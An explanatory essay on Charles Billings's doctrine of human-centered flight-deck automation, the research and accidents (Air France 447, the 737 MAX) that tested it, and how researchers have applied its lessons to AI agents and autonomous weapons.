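# Do the lessons of flight-deck automation carry over to AI agents and autonomous weapons?

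## What is human-centered automation, and what does it assume?

Human-centered automation is an approach to designing automatic systems so that their operators stay in command. It comes from commercial aviation. Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon at NASA's Ames Research Center, gave the idea its standard form in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) and developed it in a second report and a book over the next six years. People have since applied it outside aviation, most recently in arguments over how to supervise AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and weapons that pick their own targets. Whether it fits these systems depends a good deal on what Billings assumed about aircraft and pilots.

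When Billings wrote the 1991 document, airlines had about ten years' experience with highly automated two-pilot jets, and accident rates were flat or falling. But Billings saw a contrary trend in several accidents, and a larger number of lesser incidents, that seemed to come from the way crews and automation interacted. The trade association of the US airlines had complained in 1989 that the industry lacked a "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot, and Billings set out to supply one.

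### How the pilot became a supervisor

An autopilot holds an aircraft to a target. The earliest ones only kept the wings level. The autopilot on Wiley Post's solo flight around the world in 1933 steadied the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. Later models could hold a heading or altitude the pilot selected. Once precise radio beacons arrived in the 1940s and 1950s, an autopilot could follow a track between them or fly the approach to a runway.

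A flight management system is a computer that stores a route, calculates the path and speeds needed to fly it, and sends these to the autopilot as targets. The one Billings describes, from the McDonnell-Douglas MD-11, held some 32,500 navigation points, along with data on the aircraft's drag, engines and speed limits. The pilots enter a flight plan through a keypad and a small screen with 50 different pages. By 1991 a crew had to steer by hand only while taxiing out and during takeoff, and could leave the rest to the machine until the aircraft was on the runway at its destination.

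So the pilot's work changed from holding the wings level to choosing a heading, and then to editing a plan. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of the cockpit experience, describes this as a change from "direct controller" to "system monitor". Some pilots told researchers that they disliked being responsible for the flight while a silent and powerful automated system did the flying.

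In this kind of work, which engineers call supervisory control, a person directs and monitors an automatic system that does the moment-to-moment work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, breaks the supervisor's job into planning, programming the computer, watching for abnormalities, stepping in when necessary and learning from the experience. It also reprints a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan for describing how much a machine does alone. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

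Supervisors go wrong in ways that hands-on operators mostly don't, chiefly through mode errors, complacency and automation bias. A mode error is an action that would be right in one operating mode, taken while the system is in another. Rudisill gives the example of an Airbus display on which "3.3" could mean a gentle descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or, in a different mode, a steep one at 3,300 feet per minute. Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually worked. Automation bias is accepting the system's output, or failing to act without its prompt, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong. Unlike complacency, it can affect a pilot who has checked the other instruments but still accepts the computer's output.

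Two further terms describe what a supervisor can lose. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Research Council stresses that in an automated cockpit this has to include knowing the state of the automation. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Pilots often reported it, but in 1997 the Council found no objective evidence that long use of automation made their manual flying worse.

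### From responsibility to command

Billings defines human-centered automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He treats automation as a tool, one of several resources that the pilot manages. He allows that the tool might have some capacity to learn and act independently, as long as a person remains responsible for directing it.

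The basic premise of human-centered automation is that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. In the United States, this is law. Aerospace America reported in *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that federal aviation rules still hold the pilot in command responsible for the outcome however much automation is in use, even when the pilot is flying the aircraft remotely.

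Billings moves from the premise to the axiom that the human operator must be in command. This step depends on a principle of fairness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who once worked as Billings's assistant, recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management) that Billings used to argue that you cannot hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. The principle could also suggest that if a person cannot have the authority, somebody else should carry the responsibility. Billings did not draw that conclusion. Because the law held the pilot responsible, he treated any shortfall in the pilot's authority as a fault in the design.

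His second argument for command was that automation fails, and that digital computers in particular fail at unpredictable times and in unpredictable ways. Somebody has to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep the aircraft flying until the system recovers. Billings thought humans suited to this because they can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstract concepts, while computers could cope with new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. That claim was about the computers of 1991 and is now dated, but the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on it. The argument from failure also leads to a practical rule, that designers should never use automation to load an aircraft or an airspace beyond what people could handle if the automation stopped.

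Pilots can remain in command in this sense while machines do a fair amount on their own. Every jet has a yaw damper, a device that automatically counters sideways swinging. Billings accepted that automation could act alone in situations defined beforehand, provided the pilot could easily countermand it. The difficult case was envelope protection, software that stops a pilot from flying the aircraft outside set limits. The National Research Council notes that pilots of the Airbus A320 could override it only by switching off some of the flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 had "soft" limits that a crew could push through. Billings preferred soft limits because hard ones would have prevented maneuvers that pilots had used in several emergencies. Those maneuvers exceeded the legal load limits on the airframe, but in nearly all cases the pilots recovered a damaged aircraft.

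### The corollaries

If the human is to be in command, Billings argued, six further things have to be true.

- The human operator must be involved. A commander with nothing to do becomes too remote from the operation to re-enter it when the automation fails. Billings wanted crews to have "meaningful and relevant tasks" throughout a flight. One way to get there was management by consent, in which the machine waits for the pilot's approval, in place of management by exception, in which it proceeds unless the pilot objects. He saw the catch. Nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory.

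- The human operator must be informed. Without a steady flow of information about the flight, involvement becomes random. Adding more is no cure, since too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little, and nobody can predict which part an overloaded pilot will miss.

- The human operator must be able to monitor the automated systems. Pilots need this to stay on top of the situation, and also because the systems are fallible. In most aircraft of the time the crew heard about a problem only when duplicate computers disagreed or a function had broken down, and then had to take over at once. Billings thought they could do so without delay only if they had been able to follow both the state of the automation and the results of its work all along.

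- The automated systems must be predictable. A pilot monitors a machine by comparing what it does with a mental model of what it normally does, so a failure stands out only against regular behavior. Billings was strict about this. The pilot should know the full range of allowable behavior and treat anything outside it as aberrant.

- The automated systems must also be able to monitor the human. People make mistakes too, and some of them, such as a wrong navigation entry, have their effect long afterwards. There are limits to what a machine can catch. A pilot who has decided to do nothing looks exactly like a pilot who has forgotten to do something.

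- Each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent. Nobody can check another's work without knowing what the other is trying to achieve. Normally the flight plan does this job: pilots file it with air traffic control and enter it in the computer, and the controllers reply with a clearance. Communication of intent tends to break down in emergencies. In one study that Billings cites, the handling of an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases.

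Command depends on being involved, and involvement depends on having information. Getting useful information depends on being able to monitor the machine, which in turn requires the machine to be predictable. If nobody can say what normal behavior looks like, that undermines monitoring and everything that depends on it, including command.

Billings recognized that designers can't maximize every desirable quality of automation at once, and he arranged these qualities in pairs that mostly conflict. A more adaptable machine is harder to predict, and a more flexible one is harder to comprehend. He was willing to limit adaptability where a human had to monitor the machine. He also wanted automation to be "accountable", meaning that the pilot could request and receive a justification for its decisions. A collision warning may leave no time for that, and in such cases, he wrote, pilots must understand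 the system's rules so thoroughly beforehand that they already accept what it does.

As the term "human-centered automation" became popular, its meaning blurred. By 1997 the National Research Council could list eighteen meanings, from keeping the operator informed to making the job more enjoyable, and it pointed out that several of them conflict. Much of this is a complaint about a fashionable phrase, but one objection applies to Billings's axiom itself. The nuclear industry adopted the practice that any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event must be automatic, with the operator only watching, because people under stress were too slow and too unreliable. Billings's allowance for predefined situations covers part of this, but he wanted the pilot to be able to override the machine, while the nuclear engineers had concluded that the operator should not intervene. Whether final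 human authority makes a system safer seems to depend on how much time there is to act.

### What the later work added

The 1991 corollaries describe what a good system provides. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996), which drew on five more years of accidents and incidents, gave more attention to four properties of machines that hinder operators. Complexity means having more functions and modes than an operator can keep in mind. Coupling means that parts are linked, so a change in one affects others. Autonomy is the machine's capacity to act without new instructions. Opacity is the difficulty of finding out what the machine is doing and why, which in a cockpit usually meant inadequate feedback.

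Complexity, autonomy and poor feedback make each other worse. A pilot may be able to manage a complex system that reports its actions clearly, or an opaque one that acts only when told. But when a system changes its own mode without announcing it, and the change affects other functions, the pilot has very little information about what the system is doing.

Billings's 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, kept the original definition and made the broader claim that the same four problems exist in other highly dynamic domains. That claim is a starting point for applying the doctrine outside the cockpit. But even where other domains share the problems, human-centered automation may not solve them, because it depends on conditions that aviation happened to meet.

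### What the doctrine takes for granted

Human-centered automation assumes that the person in command is a trained professional. Airline pilots qualify on particular aircraft types and have their proficiency checked regularly. Even so, Billings worried that the airlines' expansion in the 1980s had produced captains with less experience than their predecessors, and he urged designers to plan for tired, distracted pilots of below-average ability. He also insisted that automation increases the training pilots need, because they must learn to operate it as well as the rest of the airplane. He noted with some relief that the aviation industry had not tended to use automation as a reason to hire less qualified people.

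The pilot also has only one vehicle to look after, usually with a colleague in the next seat. The doctrine was already hard to apply where this wasn't the case. Billings discusses a US air traffic system planned for 1999, in which controllers would rely on software to find conflicts between aircraft on irregular routes, because the traffic would be too hard to check by eye. They were to treat every alert as valid and use the automation as much as possible, but would remain responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Billings doubted that they could exercise more than limited authority under those terms, and feared that pilots would end up in the same position.

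The rule that unpredicted behavior counts as a fault also assumes a settled account of the machine's normal behavior. Flight management systems had one. Engineers specified what the system should do, and manufacturers wrote software to meet the specification, with more than 1,400 modules in the MD-11's case. Pilots could still be baffled, and their stock question about the automation was "What's it doing now?", but somebody at the manufacturer could look up the answer.

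The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, must certify that an aircraft type's design meets stated requirements before airlines may fly it. Test crews switch off many automatic features and show that they can still land safely. Other bodies investigate accidents, and a confidential NASA scheme, which Dekker credits partly to Billings, collects reports of near misses. Certification flights can cover only some conditions, failures and pilots, and Billings wondered whether that sample was good enough.

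These conditions all assume that a person can take over. If the automation fails, a crew can usually fly the airplane by hand. The main exception Billings mentions is landing in very low cloud and poor visibility, where pilots may not see well enough and the industry had automated the task.

By Billings's definition, a "fully autonomous, robotic system" is not human-centered, because the human has no critical role in it once the design is finished. The National Research Council took this to rule out roughly the top two levels of Sheridan's scale for complex decisions. Billings was limiting the scope of his concept, not arguing that such systems are unsafe or that nobody should build them. His principles give no direct guidance on how to run one.

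### The systems at issue now

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps. It may search files, write and run code, or send messages. Its overseer, the person expected to monitor, approve, stop or correct it, may be a professional engineer or someone who has just installed it. If the agent asks permission before each action, this is Billings's management by consent, with the same risk that the overseer will consent without much thought. If it runs for hours unattended, it comes close to the kind of system he left out. Much of its behavior is learned from training data rather than specified by a designer.

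An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Between activation and attack, nobody is in command of it in Billings's sense. But a person decides where, when and against what kind of target to use it, so the doctrine might still apply to that decision, or to the design and testing that come before.

Meaningful human control, a central demand in the international debate about autonomous weapons, requires that people have enough understanding of a system, and enough time and authority, to answer for what it does. Like Billings's human-centered automation, it ties authority to responsibility. But Billings started with a pilot whom the law already held responsible and worked out what the machine had to provide. Many who call for meaningful human control start with the machine and worry that there may be nobody who can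 fairly be held responsible when it kills the wrong people.

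## What did accidents and experiments show about pilots and automation?

Billings, in his 1991 report, wanted pilots to watch their automatic systems and take over when those systems failed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at both jobs. Her five-page paper is mostly about industrial process plants, with a few examples from the flight deck. It offers little data of its own, but most of the later research on pilots tests some part of it.

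### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, including rare and abnormal situations. Someone has to watch for these and either take control or call a more experienced person to do it.

Taking control requires manual skill, and Bainbridge held that this fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Taking control also requires knowledge of the process, which people retain by using it and seeing the results, and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the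 control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to act immediately has no time to. An operator also usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than normal.

Bainbridge thought watching an automated system was no easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgment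 wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide what is acceptable, and Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, but an aircraft in the air can't do that. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

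So the argument applies only where a person remains responsible for abnormal situations, those situations are rare, and the system can't safely stop. It also depends on claims about attention and memory that experiments can test.

### Do people notice when automation fails?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant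 reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), published by the same laboratory a year earlier, describes the design in more detail. The 24 adults tested faced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low setting. The researchers told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. From the fifth block on, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the routine missed, and the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. Within the constant group, there was no significant difference in complacency between people whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block and people whose routine missed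 two. The researchers' explanation was that people form an opinion of a device that always behaves the same way, and then stop revising it.

In the 1993 experiments, participants who had nothing to do except monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. This suggests that complacency depends on having other work that competes for attention, which is a milder conclusion than Bainbridge's. The result doesn't refute her, though, because even at the high setting in the 1992 report the automation failed about once every five minutes, while a pilot may wait years for a serious failure.

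Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias. They published their best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

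Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, its users got 83 right and the others 72, which more than made up for the users' extra errors on the other 12. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious those errors are, because the experiment counted every event equally, and in an aircraft one missed warning can outweigh many small improvements.

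A second experiment in the report tested remedies on 144 students, with half of the crews made up of one person and half of two. Adding a partner, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to either kind of error. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The students had only a few minutes' practice, and the researchers gave the second crew member arithmetic problems to do at the same time, so the finding about partners may not apply to airline crews. Still, Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

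### Do pilots know what the automation is doing?

Airline pilots also had trouble working out what the automation was doing. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, attribute much of this trouble to the automation's flexibility. A system with many modes lets the pilot pick the best one for the situation, but the pilot then has to know more about how the system works and keep track of which mode it is in. The mode can also change without a new command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude.

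The two researchers had earlier collected accounts of such surprises from 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the flight management computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots had found the problem and started down, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

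Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown that aircraft type in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but on several unusual tasks more than 14 made mistakes.

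One of these was a question about how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Later in the flight the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the right display, because the main sign of the failure was that certain symbols disappeared.

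These pilots were paying attention, but they had gaps in their understanding that normal flights never exposed and the displays did little to correct. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The takeoff question may exaggerate the danger, since the pilots only had to describe what they would do. In a real takeoff, a moving throttle might have jogged their memories, though they would have had little time to remember.

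### Which skills fade?

In 2014 a NASA-led team, Casner, Geven and colleagues, published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a more direct test of deskilling than any available to the National Research Council in 1997. Its results distinguish between two things that people often group together as "flying skills". The researchers watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with full automation, then by hand with a computer display showing them which way to steer, and then by hand from the raw instrument readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they scored how often the pilots made operationally significant errors in speed, altitude or course.

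Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that instrument scanning and manual control remained strong even among pilots who said they seldom practiced. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Stephen Casner, who led the study, told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position is "flat-out intellectual work".

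Bainbridge was therefore too pessimistic about manual control, at least in this case, but more accurate about knowledge and the ability to keep track of events. The sample of sixteen pilots is small, and the study does not settle how people will perform if they learn to fly with automation from the start. Bainbridge had worried about this, writing that the first generation of monitors relied on skills acquired in manual work, which later generations would not have.

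Brief periods of automation seem harmless. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back to the participants, who performed it about as well as before. This result gives some support to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should take regular turns at manual control.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three hours and 40 minutes after takeoff, ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarizes the official French investigation, which found that the speed readings then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law. The captain had left the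 cockpit, and one of the two copilots at the controls made inputs that destabilized the aircraft.

He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. The speed readings were correct again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

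The accident fits nearly every part of Bainbridge's account of taking over from automation. The crew had to take control without warning, at night, with unreliable instruments and no time to build up a picture of the situation. They had not trained for manual flight at high altitude. They were also used to the Airbus's envelope protection, which in normal operation stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Alternate law removed that protection at almost the same time as they lost their speed readings and autopilot.

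The design also gave them misleading feedback. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, because the computer treated those readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back on.

Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so it is too simple to say that automation had eroded the pilots' flying skills. The accident shows that a sudden handover can cause a qualified crew to lose control, but it can't show how much lost practice, missing training and confusing signals each contributed.

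### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved a different problem. The pilots were already flying by hand when software moved the aircraft's tail in response to a false reading.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who knew the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training, which was an important selling point. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about how MCAS worked.

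On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with the switches on his control wheel, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who didn't counter the movements as strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing had assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because an existing procedure, switching off the electric motor that moved the tail, covered any unwanted movement, whatever the cause. Some evidence supports this. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. But the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewing the certification in 2019, found a serious weakness in Boeing's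 simulator tests, in which test pilots had faced only the nose-down movement. The actual sensor failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crew had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, but a second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but they had left the engines at takeoff power, and at that speed the force on the tail made the manual wheel extremely hard to turn. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

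In Billings's terms, Boeing had left the Lion Air pilots uninformed and given them no practical way to monitor or predict MCAS. They would not have learned what it was from more practice at ordinary hand-flying. The second crash shows that informing operators isn't enough if the machine leaves them too little time or physical means to act on the information.

### The overall safety record

Despite these accidents and experiments, the overall safety record doesn't show that automation made flying more dangerous. Billings himself acknowledged that accident rates had not risen as cockpits became more automated, and flying has since become much safer. MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death had fallen from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

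Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement, because airlines also got better engines, weather information, collision warnings and training over the same period. But the figures make it hard to argue that automation has done more harm than good in airline flying as a whole. The experiments are consistent with these figures. Skitka's students did badly when the aid was wrong but better on average, because it was usually right. Researchers create the automation failures they study, so their results show how people perform after a failure, but not how often failures happen. Accident investigations also rarely cover the accidents that automation prevented.

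The case for human-centered automation therefore depends on whether better design could prevent the remaining accidents without giving up automation's gains.

### Three kinds of lesson

People who cite "the lessons of aviation" often mean three quite different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

When people have other work, they check a consistently behaving machine less. They also often follow its advice against better evidence, and they lose track of a situation they aren't actively managing. These findings are about people, so they could also hold for someone supervising a very different machine, even one whose workings nobody understands. But the effects depend on the job. In the laboratory, complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and skill loss can affect only people who had the skill to begin with. Many of the experiments used students or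 other volunteers, so the results are easier to apply to untrained users, but the size of the effects in professionals is less certain.

The machine should show its current mode, behave predictably, fail obviously and leave the operator enough time and means to intervene. The findings about people explain why these properties would be useful, but they can't show that engineers can provide them. The makers of airliner software can design a display around its specification. If a machine has no such specification, its overseers may be just as complacent as pilots, but the aviation remedy won't be available. Machines could also have all of these properties but be too fast or too numerous for anyone to make use of them.

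The institutions around pilots, namely training, certification, accident investigation and incident reporting, depend more on law, money and a manageable number of operators than on the technology. A government could require incident reports about a system that nobody can fully explain, and a company could sell a clear and predictable system to people with no training. Having these institutions doesn't guarantee that they work. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

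The repairs to the MAX show that problems with the machine, the institutions and pilots' attention are separate. Before letting the plane fly again in the United States in November 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit the system's authority so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. It also required simulator training for the crews. The first two changes were to the machine and the third was institutional. Pilots' capacity for attention was the same as before, so the regulator had to allow for its limits.

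## Who carried the flight-deck lessons over to AI, and on what argument?

Some of the researchers who produced the flight-deck findings were among the first to apply them to AI. In February 1997 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on human-centered systems in Arlington, Virginia. Billings gave a plenary talk, and David Woods, who had studied mode errors with Nadine Sarter, contributed a paper on software agents. The term then meant programs that would sort someone's mail or book a trip without step-by-step instructions.

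### The 1997 workshop

Billings told the workshop that he was a user of computer products, not a computer scientist, and then offered his aviation principles as rules for intelligent systems in general. Ellis (2011) reproduces them in *Automation and Intelligent Systems*. The six corollaries are close to those of 1991, but the premise is much broader. The earlier premise concerned pilots and the safety of a flight, and aviation law supported it. The new one, "Humans are responsible for outcomes in human-machine systems," covers hospitals, power plants and mail-sorting programs, and had no comparable support. Billings said he was convinced that the principles held in many domains, but the failures he offered as evidence came from aviation.

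He also added peripheralization, brittleness and clumsiness to the list of problems, alongside complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Peripheralization happens when a machine's reliability distances its operators from the details of the work until they stop caring about them. A brittle system performs well under the conditions its designers planned for and unpredictably elsewhere. A clumsy one leaves the operator idle when things go well and needs attention when the operator is already busy.

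Woods's paper was also about "clumsy automation", a term that Guy Boy, in a chapter on artificial agents, credits to Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits. *Clumsy automation and user surprises* (Nova 2006) reprints passages in which Woods pointed out that the builders of earlier automation had hoped it would take over work, free up attention and hide complexity, and that promoters of software agents were now promising the same things. His studies of incidents, accidents and simulated flights suggested that machines that were powerful but "silent and difficult to direct" had instead made the work more complicated.

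Woods blamed what he called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job as it was. According to Ellis's summary, the operator acquires new tasks, such as keeping track of the machine, and needs new knowledge to do them. If the machine handles a problem badly, the operator's only option may be to switch it off and do everything by hand.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that automation is most likely to surprise people when it acts without having just been given an instruction, when its users don't fully understand how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They report the same patterns among physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care. Evidence from both fields supports a general lesson better than aviation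 incidents alone, although physicians, like pilots, are trained professionals.

Their remedy was to make automation a "team player". *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduced this to two requirements: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next (observability), and to redirect it without taking over completely (directability).

The design researcher Donald Norman made the comparison independently of the workshop, in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997). He counted automated flight control among the closest predecessors of intelligent agents and cited pilots' complaint that they felt "out of the loop". He also thought agents might differ from flight control by forming their own goals, dealing with people in human-like ways, and conflicting with other agents unknown to their makers. Norman expected people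 to want a report of every action at first and to find complete reports annoying once they trusted the agent. He still wanted agents to keep the full record available so that users could trace and undo what had happened.

Even at the workshop, "human-centered" had more than one meaning. Billings was in a discussion group with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The group's report, *Serving Human Needs Through Human Centered Systems* by Lesk, Wiederhold and colleagues, recommends that designers start from people's tasks, allow for their skills, measure the benefit to them and adapt to their changing needs. Under its criteria, people should also feel that they solved a problem themselves rather than handed it to a "black box". These criteria suit a medical database or a library catalog, but they leave out responsibility, which was Billings's starting point.

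### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recalls his public debates in early 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, developed that position into a framework. He mainly criticizes Sheridan's ten-level scale, on which each increase in automation appears to reduce human control. Shneiderman treats automation and control as separate dimensions and argues that a good design can have high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to focus on something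 else.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. A drip that delivers morphine at a fixed rate has little automation and gives the patient little control. Sensors that vary the dose could add automation, but they wouldn't give the patient more control, and they can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design has the trigger and the overdose limits, uses machine learning to adjust the dose to the patient, and adds a control center where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps.

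He doesn't want high human control everywhere. An airbag, for example, has to work without any because there is no time for it. His example of excessive automation is the 737 MAX, since Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed. He also thinks excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he approves of the interlock that stops pilots from using reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

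These examples show that high automation and high human control can go together, but people mostly control what the machine should do. An elevator passenger chooses a floor but isn't expected to monitor the brakes, because redundant safety systems deal with a broken cable. A pilot has to choose the destination and also catch failures. The staff watching hundreds of pumps would have to supervise as a pilot does, and Shneiderman's framework gives little reason to think they would do it well. He acknowledges this gap, listing deskilling and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the open questions. He also thinks complex, poorly understood tasks need both high automation and high human control, and he places these tasks at the research frontier.

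### The AI as co-pilot

Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates. Sellen and Horvitz (2024), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, are more comfortable with the idea of a computer as a teammate. Both work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. They describe an AI co-pilot as one that converses with the user, has some agency in pursuing shared goals and can take over tasks when needed. But they also write that "the co-pilot is not the pilot," and that the human makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility.

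They take four lessons from aviation, mostly by way of Bainbridge:

- **Vigilance.** People are poor at watching for rare events, and jobs that consist mainly of monitoring cause stress and ill health. When autopilots were new, some specialists suggested that computers should monitor pilots instead.
- **Takeover.** Someone who has been out of the loop lacks the awareness to step in. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on a Boeing 747's autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Sellen and Horvitz also cite studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control responded more slowly to hazards.
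- **Deskilling.** People who do less of the work themselves may never develop a working understanding of the system, especially of AI systems that are already hard to make sense of.
- **Trust.** People show the same automation bias with AI that pilots showed with autopilots.

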